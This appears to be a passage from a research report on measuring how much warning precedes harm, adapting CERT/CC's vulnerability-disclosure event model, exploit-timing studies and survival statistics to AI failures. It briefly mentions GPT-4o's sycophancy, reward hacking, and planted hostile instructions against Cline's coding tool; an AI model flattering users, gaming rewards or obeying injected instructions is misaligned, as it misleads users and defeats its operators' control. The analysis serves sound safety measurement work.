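Earlier models included a single event for the creation of an exploit (a working method of attack). Outsiders can seldom observe this event because criminals keep their exploits secret. Householder and Spring replaced it with two events that people can often observe and that can happen in either order.

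Six events can occur in 720 different orders, but the model has three rules that exclude most of them:

- The vendor must know about the flaw before it has a fix, and must have a fix before anyone can deploy it.
- If the public finds out before the vendor, the vendor finds out immediately afterwards.
- If somebody publishes an exploit before the public knows about the flaw, the public finds out immediately afterwards.

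The rule about fixes allows only one of the six possible orders of its three events, which reduces the 720 possible orders of all six events to 120. The other two rules reduce these to the 70 listed in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*. In the best of the 70, the vendor learns of the flaw and deploys a fix before the public knows about it, and the exploit and the attacks come last.

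The histories of real vulnerabilities also vary a lot. Duo, a security company, described an analysis in which only 16% of vulnerabilities followed one particular sequence of events.

### What chance alone would produce

Even if events came in random order, a vendor would often learn of flaws before anyone attacked them, so doing so is not necessarily a sign of vigilance. Householder and Spring therefore calculate a baseline by building each history one event at a time, with every event that the rules allow equally likely to come next. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* gives the results, three of which are easy to derive by hand.

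The first event can be vendor awareness, public awareness, a public exploit or an attack. In the first three cases, the vendor learns of the flaw before any attack, because public news reaches it immediately. If all four events are equally likely to come first, the probability that the vendor knows before any attack is 0.75.

The probability that a fix is ready before any attack is 0.375. The vendor must learn of the flaw before any attack, which has a probability of 0.75, and after that the fix and the attack are equally likely to come first.

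The probability that a fix is deployed before the public learns of the flaw is about 0.037. The vendor must learn of the flaw before the public does and before anyone publishes an exploit, which has a probability of one third. The fix must then be ready before either event, and then deployed before either event, each with a probability of one third. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/27.

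These figures depend on how "chance" is defined. Public awareness comes before attacks 67% of the time by the step-by-step method, but only 59% of the time if each of the 70 histories is equally likely. CERT/CC prefers the step-by-step method because each event in a real case depends on what has already happened.

CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* turns the baseline into a score:

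skill = (observed frequency − chance frequency) / (1 − chance frequency)

A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the desired order always occurs. A vendor that achieves each of the three orders above in 70% of cases scores −0.20 (worse than chance) for learning of flaws before attacks, 0.52 for having a fix ready before attacks, and 0.69 for deploying the fix before the public knows.

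CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the method to 2,694 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew about the vulnerability in 2,610 cases (97%) and before any observed attack in 2,655 (99%). The formula, which corrects for chance, gives scores of 0.965 and 0.977. CERT/CC reports scores of 0.969 and 0.986 for the whole period, but these match the uncorrected frequencies.

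Both scores probably overstate Microsoft's skill. Every history in the model includes an attack, but many real vulnerabilities are never attacked. A flaw that is never attacked counts as fixed before attack, however long the fix took. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, about 4%. CERT/CC acknowledges that its measure of "skill" includes every reason for beating the baseline, including a shortage of attackers. It suggests comparing a team with other teams instead of with chance, which would remove some of this advantage.

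The model also doesn't account for the time between events. CERT/CC's *Limitations and Future Work* points out that a fix one week before an attack counts the same as a fix three months before it, though the longer gap gives people far more time to install it. Deployment isn't really a single event either, because some users install a fix years after others. CERT/CC suggests setting a threshold for deployment, such as 80% of vulnerable systems.

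Publishing an exploit may encourage attackers. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that when exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Part of that difference could arise because researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws, but the finding is still a reason to be careful about treating a documentation date as independent of the incident that follows.

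### Measuring how long attackers take

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras found a way to date attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They had records of the files downloaded to 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, then searched the records for the first download of each file. If that download came before the vulnerability was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack, an attack on a flaw that is not yet public.

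*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports 18 vulnerabilities that were exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. Because the download records began only in February 2008, some attacks may have started earlier than recorded, and Bilge and Dumitras advise reading the durations as minimums. The method also missed about eight known zero-day vulnerabilities a year, partly because some attacks leave no program file to search for.

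The Symantec records, like Anthropic's transcripts of the false murder tip, contained the evidence long before anyone looked for it. But researchers could not use them to establish every date. Bilge and Dumitras write that it is generally impossible to tell whether the vendor or the criminals discovered a flaw first.

Later measurements differ widely, partly because people summarise them differently. In the 2020 study by Householder and colleagues, the median time to a public exploit was two days, but a few very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days. A reader who saw only the mean would think that defenders typically had three months.

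The choice of record can matter even more. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tracks how long attackers take to exploit vulnerabilities. Its average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate as −7 days, so on average attacks came before the patch. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same trend, gives a mean of 830 days for vulnerabilities from 2018, about 13 times Mandiant's figure. Its median falls from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025.

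Much of the Clock's decline probably comes from the records it uses to date attacks. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains that many of the Clock's attack dates are the days when catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities listed the flaws. The best-known catalogue, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), opened on 3 November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw on the day of its disclosure in 2018, its CISA listing would still come at least 1,038 days later.

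For some older flaws, the Clock instead uses a date from a database of exploit code, so its data mix attacks with published exploits. The recent figures are probably too low, because not enough time has passed for long delays to appear among vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025.

Jericho.blog points out that the Clock's website defined its end point as confirmed exploitation on one page and as an available exploit on another. It also compares the Clock's 320 zero-day vulnerabilities for 2024 with the 89 in VulnDB, a commercial database. The blogger works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but the objection about definitions still holds.

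Attack times may well have shortened, since Mandiant's figures also fell. But the size of the fall is uncertain, and people already use the steeper estimate in policy arguments. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites medians of 771 days and zero to argue that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act rests on outdated assumptions.

### What the open records contain

The most careful recent attempt to date these events is the November 2026 study by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. They collected all 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation in one large public database system and asked how many of the dates they could establish from open records.

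Their software takes the earliest accurate record of each event, because the event cannot have happened after it was recorded. It accepts only structured fields with a defined meaning, such as a vendor's dated fix, and ignores free text, with one exception. It counts a linked record only if that record is marked as describing the same vulnerability, because databases also link related but different ones.

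The software stores each date with its precision and a reference to the exact record and field that supplied it. A date without a time could mean any moment that day. The software treats a timestamp of exactly midnight the same way, because many publishers use midnight to mean "some time on this date".

| Event | Vulnerabilities with a date | Share of 3,758 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3,756 | 99.9% |
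| Public disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Public exploit | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
| Report to the vendor, or the vendor's acknowledgement | 0 | 0% |

The last row means that nobody could use these records to test whether vendors beat the 0.75 baseline for learning of flaws before attacks.

The 84% of vulnerabilities without a dated patch may still have been patched. Of these, 821 have a link labelled as a patch but no date for it. Heng and colleagues searched by hand and found fixes for 305 of 312 vulnerabilities in Java software. Their sample was not limited to exploited flaws, but the contrast suggests that many dates exist in places that automated tools don't read. The hand search covered more than 3,000 links and took about 1,000 hours, or over three hours per vulnerability.

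Hand searching still requires assumptions. Heng and colleagues found the fix came before disclosure in 86% of cases. When the timing was unclear, they generally assumed the fix came first unless the vendor said otherwise, so the true share could be lower.

The exploitation dates in the Luxembourg study are nearly complete but often poor. Of these dates, 2,401 (64%) are just the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability. Only 875 are first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. CISA listed 287 vulnerabilities on the day its catalogue opened, and 1,041 of the exploitation dates fall on days when somebody listed or imported a large batch. *Ties at the Top* (2026) warns that a vulnerability's absence from the CISA catalogue doesn't show that nobody has exploited it.

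Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had both an exploitation date and a patch date for 590 vulnerabilities. They excluded 135 because the exploitation date fell on a batch day, and 89 because the two dates were too close to put in order. Of the remaining 366, the patch date came first in 307 cases, by a median of 188 days, and the exploitation date came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

For 50 of the 59 vulnerabilities, the exploitation date was the date of a catalogue listing. The attacks probably began earlier, which would make the true interval between exploitation and patch longer. The patch date was often that of a distributor such as Red Hat, which packages other people's software. The original developers may have released their fix sooner, which would make the interval shorter. These dates therefore don't show that attackers typically had a week before a patch arrived.

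### How one label changed 40% of the dates

The first run of the study, on 28 October 2026, gave very different results. It found 5,620 exploited vulnerabilities, of which 458 seemed to have been exploited before disclosure. But 2,225 of the exploitation dates (40%) came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. These dates recorded when somebody published an exploit, which does not show that anyone used it in an attack.

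The mistake arose because the program that collected the Exploit-DB entries had no label for proofs of concept and stored them as "exploited". Correcting the label reduced the number of vulnerabilities to 3,574 and the number exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. The median delay between exploitation and a later patch fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days.

Another error came from a catalogue that had filled in 375 listing dates with the time each vulnerability's own record was published. Taken literally, these dates would mean that attackers exploited the vulnerabilities at the moment of disclosure or a fraction of a second before. They would have raised the final count of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157.

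None of these corrections changed the arithmetic. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found the errors because they could trace each date to its source, and they would have missed them in a spreadsheet containing only the dates.

Anyone compiling dates for AI failures could easily repeat the Exploit-DB collector's mistake, for example by counting PromptLock as an attack. Each date in an AI dataset therefore needs a link to the sentence or field that supports it.

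### What transfers to AI failures

A chance baseline can also be calculated for AI failures, though the numbers will differ from those for software vulnerabilities. A simple version includes only first documentation, first mitigation and first serious incident, and assumes that mitigation must follow documentation. If each permitted event is equally likely to come next, documentation precedes the incident half the time, and mitigation precedes it a quarter of the time. A study that found that documentation came before the incident in half of all AI failures would therefore be weak evidence that researchers are good at foreseeing harm.

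Some AI failures fit the full six-event model fairly well. One example is the flaw in Cline's coding tool, which affected one product from one company. Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately 27 days before somebody planted hostile instructions. If his report made Cline aware of the flaw, Cline knew before the attack, but that order has a 75% chance under the baseline. Cline's first fix came after the instructions were planted.

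Software vulnerability records are a much less suitable model for general behaviours such as sycophancy. Nobody has issued a common identifier for sycophancy, and researchers disagree about whether it is one failure or several. Two studies can therefore use the same name for different behaviours, which is hard to do with an identifier such as CVE-2021-44228.

Affected versions are also hard to list. The faulty update of April 2025 and the version that replaced it were both called GPT-4o. Even a precise version number would identify only the model, while the behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the length of the conversation and what the user says.

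There is also usually no record of when an AI model's faulty behaviour began. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) dates flaws in the Linux operating system by the code changes that introduced and fixed them. These dates are approximate, but training a model leaves no comparable record. OpenAI named a probable contributor to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but older models were sycophantic too, so this does not show when the behaviour began.

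The biggest difference between software vulnerabilities and AI failures is that a software fix is easier to verify. A programmer can often identify the faulty code and test whether the attack still works. Software fixes can still fail, and Log4j needed a second release because its first fix was incomplete in some configurations. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o, a large improvement, but no particular score marks the point at which sycophancy is fixed.

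Two of the model's rules also need changing. Vendors don't learn of AI failures as soon as the public does, and sometimes no vendor exists yet. Lenat described reward hacking in 1983, decades before OpenAI existed. AI failures can also cause harm without an attacker, so "attacks observed" would have to become "harm observed". Harm is harder to recognise when it takes the form of bad advice in a private conversation.

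AI companies have an advantage in deploying fixes because most people use chatbots on the developer's servers, where the developer can change the model for everyone without waiting for users to install anything. CERT/CC notes that vendors of hosted software can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, before the public knows about the flaw. The 0.037 baseline would therefore be too easy to beat for a hosted chatbot, though it might still suit a model that people download and run themselves.

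Researchers can record a flaw in a particular AI product in almost the same format as a software vulnerability, with an identifier, the affected versions and the date of the fix. For a model's behaviour, the closest equivalent to a patch date is the first day on which a specified version of the model was available and met a preset target on a specified test.

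## Selection, missing reports and unfinished cases in lead-time statistics

Each lead time describes one failure, so a researcher has to combine many of them to estimate how much warning AI failures usually give. The estimate can be badly wrong even if every date is right, because the sample may leave out certain kinds of failure, some incidents may be missing from every record, and many documented failures have not yet caused a serious incident.

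### How the choice of cases biases a sample

Listing the worst known incidents and searching backwards for the first description of each failure finds plenty of warnings, because the resulting sample includes only failures that went on to do harm.

Suppose researchers have documented 100 failures, and ten of these later caused a serious incident. Someone who starts from the ten incidents will correctly find that a warning came before every one. But this result suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out the 90 documented failures that have not caused a serious incident so far. A person who has just read a new warning and wants to know what is likely to follow needs a result based on all 100.

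Searching backwards from serious incidents drops every unfinished case, which makes the usual wait between warning and harm look too short. But famous disasters get the most thorough searches, which turn up older documents and make their measured lead times longer.

A vague warning can also match an incident by chance. Allmendinger and colleagues worked backwards from 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had described in US securities filings. In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed a risk of the same type. The figure was still 45% when the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year, so the overall match rate was no better than chance. The rate was slightly above chance for system failures (62%, against 54% after shuffling) and far below it for harms to society such as disinformation (1%, against 29%). Other studies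 that work backwards from incidents could run a similar check by pairing their incidents with warnings about different failures.

Starting from documented warnings avoids survivorship bias but leaves out failures that nobody described until they did harm. Those failures have lead times of zero or less, so omitting them makes the typical lead time look longer than it is.

Failures that developers find and fix before release may leave no public record. Many of them would have had no incident, so leaving them out makes failures look more likely to cause harm, and quicker to do so, than they are.

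A similar problem arises when a mitigation introduced after publication prevents the incident. The lead time never ends, so a study of completed cases leaves out the warnings that did the most good and gives too much weight to those that people ignored or could not act on.

A better sample includes every failure documented in a set period, whether or not harm followed, and the failures that first became known through an incident. Unfinished cases may then make up most of the data, as they do in the Governance Lag Index (81 of 90).

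### A worked example with unfinished cases

Suppose a study follows ten documented failures. Four lead to a serious incident, after 6, 12, 18 and 30 months. The other six have not led to one when their follow-up ends, after 10, 15, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months.

The median of the four completed lead times is 15 months, halfway between 12 and 18. This is too short, because it excludes three failures that went at least three years without an incident. Treating the six unfinished cases as if each had an incident on its last day of observation raises the median to 21 months, which is still too short because those incidents have not happened.

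The Kaplan–Meier method comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. It uses each unfinished case for as long as its follow-up lasts. At each incident, the method takes the share of failures under observation that got through that month without one, and multiplies it by the shares from all earlier incidents:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every incident up to time t

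Here n is the number of failures under observation just before the incident, d is the number that have their first serious incident at that time, and S(t) is the estimated share that have not yet had one.

| Month | What happens | Under observation just before | Share that get through | Estimated share without an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Incident | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 10 | Follow-up ends | 9 | | 0.900 |
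| 12 | Incident | 8 | 7/8 | 0.788 |
| 15 | Follow-up ends | 7 | | 0.788 |
| 18 | Incident | 6 | 5/6 | 0.656 |
| 24 | Follow-up ends | 5 | | 0.656 |
| 30 | Incident | 4 | 3/4 | 0.492 |
| 36, 48, 60 | Follow-up ends | 3, 2, 1 | | 0.492 |

The estimated median is the first month in which the share falls to 0.5 or less. This is month 30, twice the median for the completed cases.

The estimate is fragile because it rests on only four incidents. Greenwood's formula, the standard one, gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 86% for the share without an incident at 30 months. If the failure that left the study at 24 months had stayed in until month 31 without an incident, the final share would be 52.5%. The study would then have no median, because the share would never have fallen to 50%.

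The method also assumes that failures whose follow-up ends early have the same future risk as those still under observation. This is reasonable if follow-up ends only because the study does, but much less so if it ends because somebody fixed the failure, since developers may fix the most dangerous failures first.

How to treat fixed failures depends on the question. To estimate how often failures lead to harm in practice, given that some are fixed, a researcher should keep permanently fixed failures in the calculation as cases that can no longer cause an incident. If the failures that left at 10 and 15 months had been permanently fixed, the estimated share with an incident by month 30 would drop from 51% to 42%, and there would again be no median.

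Another assumption is that old and new failures face similar risks. Only failures documented by December 2021 can have 60 months of follow-up in December 2026. Their first year of follow-up came before ChatGPT's release, so their long periods without an incident may be a poor guide to the risks of a failure documented today.

The ten failures should also be independent. If several are varieties of prompt injection, one attack could end several lead times at once, and the sample contains less information than ten independent failures would.

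Finally, the method assumes that the study's data include every serious incident. If unreported incidents had occurred at months 14 and 20 in the cases that left the study at 15 and 24 months, the true median would be 20 months, not 30.

### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. The table applies these filters to two kinds of harm, adapted from the paper's examples of likely and unlikely entries. The percentages are invented.

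| Filter | What has to happen | A US chatbot gives a shocking answer | A credit model outside the English-speaking world penalises certain postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | 95% | 50% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 40% |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 20% |
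| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 30% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 90% |
| All six | | 66% | 0.5% |

Each percentage is the share of harms that pass a filter, among those that passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying the six gives the share that pass every filter. No single filter stops more than 80% of the credit harms that reach it, but together the six stop more than 99%.

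These losses delay the first *recorded* incident and lengthen the lead time by the same amount. If each harm has the same independent probability *p* of passing all six filters, an average of 1/*p* − 1 harms go unrecorded before one is recorded. The average is about half a harm for the chatbot and 184 for the credit model. If harms happen once a week, the first recorded incident is a few days late for the chatbot and about three and a half years late for the credit model.

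Reports of real harms are not independent. Once a newspaper has exposed one biased credit model, other journalists look for more, so the first recorded case may lead to the discovery of several others.

There is little evidence on how much each filter removes. For detection, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly verifiable failures of AI systems in use and classed 53% as "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, weeks or months later. The sample is small and comes from one independent researcher. It also can't include failures that nobody noticed, so the true share may be higher.

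Bajaj's example of the British Post Office's Horizon system shows how attribution can fail, although Horizon was accounting software and would not usually count as AI. The Post Office treated the system's figures as correct, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Everyone could see the apparent shortfalls, but for years they were blamed on the branch operators instead of the software.

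Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their securities filings. Companies can disclose incidents elsewhere, but researchers can't rely on these filings to supply missing dates.

### News, language and the people who submit reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel or emotional, or that cause a measurable harm such as a death. The recorded date of the first fatal crash may therefore be close to the true date. For a slow or technical harm, the first incident is more likely to be recorded late or not at all, which makes the lead time too long or leaves the case unfinished.

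Self-driving cars allow a rare check on news-based records, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no incident in 57% of the months. They concluded that statistical models of such data are inadequate for judging risk by themselves, and recommended that experts who know the technology use the models as one source of evidence.

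News coverage also changes over time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that public interest in AI raises the number of incidents recorded in the AIID, while failures that have become routine get less coverage. They suspect that under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

From 2023 to 2025, the AIID's count of incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while business spending on access to leading models grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues interpret a broader comparison of incidents and usage as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use. But the figures would look much the same if journalists had stopped reporting routine failures, and lead times would then seem to grow even if harm occurred as quickly as before.

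Companies' own statistics don't solve this problem. Trout and colleagues explain that counts of banned accounts and removed content mix harms that happened with harms that the company prevented. They also rise when a company spends more on detection. (The report's lead author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in how people measure these risks.)

Language bias is widely acknowledged but poorly measured. Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases over-represent events reported in English, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Five American companies account for 76% of the incidents matched to filings in the second study, but this is weak evidence of language bias because the study could match only companies that file with the US securities regulator.

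A researcher who searches only in English may miss both early incidents and early descriptions of a failure, so the calculated lead time could be too long or too short.

A few people also strongly influence what enters the AIID. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 4,932 (84%) of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors seem to submit passively, when they happen to read about an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors of the database.

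The earliest entry for a failure can depend on what a few contributors read and how much time they had. If they miss the first incident, the measured lead time is too long. A contributor with a special interest may find early cases of one failure while nobody looks for those of another, which makes comparisons between the two unfair.

The choice of database can matter even more. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID. In the combined data, only the OECD entries had full dates, and the others generally had just a year. When an incident is dated only by year, the lead time leading up to it is uncertain by up to 12 months.

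Databases and news coverage can also be sources for each other. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, it led to a Guardian article whose headline described the post as a study. If somebody then submitted that article to the database, one claim could appear to have two independent sources. This could make weak evidence for the date of the first incident look stronger, though it would not change the date itself.

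### Reporting lag and recent data

Some incidents that look missing are only late. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date came a median of 117 days later, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days. Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay of 170 days for the 75 self-driving incidents.

A study that ends today misses incidents that have happened but have not yet been reported. An incident from two months ago can appear only if somebody reported it within two months. This cut-off, known as truncation, makes some recent failures look unfinished when they are not, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of lead time is too long. It also makes reporting look faster than it is, because only the quick reports of recent incidents have arrived.

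Insurers also have to account for cyber incidents that are reported late. The hotel company Marriott suffered a major breach in 2014 that became public only in 2018. Sangari and Dallal, in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, use the delays in older data to estimate how many incidents have happened but not yet been reported.

An invented example shows how the correction works. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year. Half of the reports appear in the same year, 30% a year later and the remaining 20% two years later. At the end of 2026, a researcher who doesn't know these percentages would see the following reports:

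| Year of incident | Same-year reports | Reports one year later | Reports two years later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | Still to come | 80 |
| 2026 | 50 | Still to come | Still to come | 50 |

The totals suggest that incidents have halved. Pooling the 230 reports would also overstate the share that appear in the same year, at 65% (150 of 230), because the later years have had no time to produce slow reports.

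The correction starts with the longest delay. Only the 2024 incidents are old enough to show a two-year delay, and 20 of those 100 had one. So 80% of reports appear within a year, and the 80 reports for 2025 imply 80 / 0.8 = 100 incidents. Sixty of the 200 incidents from 2024 and 2025 had a one-year delay, or 30%. That leaves 50% for the same year, so the 50 reports for 2026 also imply 50 / 0.5 = 100 incidents. In general:

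corrected count = reported count / F(a)

where F(a) is the share of incidents that become public by the time they are *a* years old. The example assumes that no report takes longer than two years. No method can learn about longer delays from data that contain none.

Sangari and Dallal estimate that organisations discovered only 8% to 18% of incidents almost immediately, while most of the others took much longer to become public. The delays also changed over time, so they estimated them separately for overlapping two-year periods. The uncorrected data showed fewer incidents in recent years, but the counts corrected for these delays had been rising since 2016.

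Sangari and Dallal then tested whether the correction could predict how many incidents the database would contain a year later. The corrected counts from the end of 2017 were close for older months but too low for recent ones. Those from the end of 2018 were generally too high, except for the most recent months. The upward trend is therefore more believable than the exact counts.

Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, studied breach notices that companies must file by law in eight US states, which removes the influence of news coverage. They found that reporting delays were getting longer. A method that assumes constant delays would therefore allow for too few late reports and underestimate the number of recent breaches.

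Reporting delays also differ between industries. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found longer delays in finance and insurance than in education, health care or public administration. AI incidents range from car crashes to biased credit decisions, so a single correction for reporting delay would probably be wrong for most of them.

Delay models are of limited use for lead times because they estimate how many incidents are missing, but not which failures those incidents belong to. It may be more practical to end the follow-up some time before the search date. For a search on 5 December 2026, ending it 485 days earlier, on 7 August 2025, would leave time for about three quarters of the latest incidents to be reported, if the delays in Allmendinger and colleagues' data are typical. That share is probably too high, because the slowest reports are not yet in that data.

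Regular copies of a database would help to measure its reporting delays directly. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) used weekly copies of an armed-conflict database, saved between June 2024 and June 2025, to see when each event first appeared. AI researchers could do the same with incident databases.

### Earlier detection without later harm

Better detection can also lengthen the lead time without changing when the harm happens. Doctors call this lead-time bias. Suppose a cancer causes symptoms at age 67 and kills the patient at 70. Without screening, the patient survives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 60 but treatment makes no difference, the patient survives ten years after diagnosis and still dies at 70.

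For prompt injection, counting from Preamble's private report instead of the first public examples adds 131 days to the lead time for the theft of May 2026 but doesn't change the date of the theft. As developers test their models more thoroughly, they may document failures earlier, which would lengthen lead times even if nobody uses the extra time.

To find out whether earlier detection helps, researchers need to measure the harm itself. Medical trials compare death rates between people who were offered screening and people who were not. For AI, researchers could measure the time from a product's release to its first incident, since finding a failure earlier doesn't change the release date. They could also compare how often similar products cause harm, depending on whether their developers knew about the failure. Neither method is as good as a randomised trial, because developers who look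 for failures may also be more careful in other ways.

Cancer screening has a second bias that probably applies to AI failures. Slow-growing cancers are detectable for longer, so a periodic test is more likely to catch them than fast-growing ones. Similarly, researchers have more chances to document a failure that takes years to cause harm than one that causes harm within a week of release. A sample of documented failures will therefore contain too many slow ones, and its typical lead time will be longer than that of failures in general.

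### Warnings that proved false

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have made the patient ill. The equivalent for AI is a documented failure that would never have caused a serious incident. Histories of disasters leave such failures out, so looking for warnings that turned out to be wrong is a useful check on survivorship bias.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that was not real or was only minor. The four concerned swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In many of the others, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or regulators had never acted.

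The study is better evidence that critics are often too quick to call a warning false than that only 5% of warnings are false. Its 88 cases were alleged false alarms, not a sample of all warnings, and its definition excluded warnings that never led to regulation. An obscure warning that everyone ignored and that came to nothing would be missing for the same reason it is missing from histories of disasters.

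There seems to be no comparable review of AI warnings. Such a review would need to start with a complete list of warnings from a set period, such as every failure described in one year's system cards, and follow each one. It would also need a category for unsettled cases, like the one Hansen and colleagues used. When a documented AI failure has caused no known harm after five years, the dates alone are not enough to tell whether it is harmless, has been successfully mitigated, has caused unreported harm or will cause harm later.
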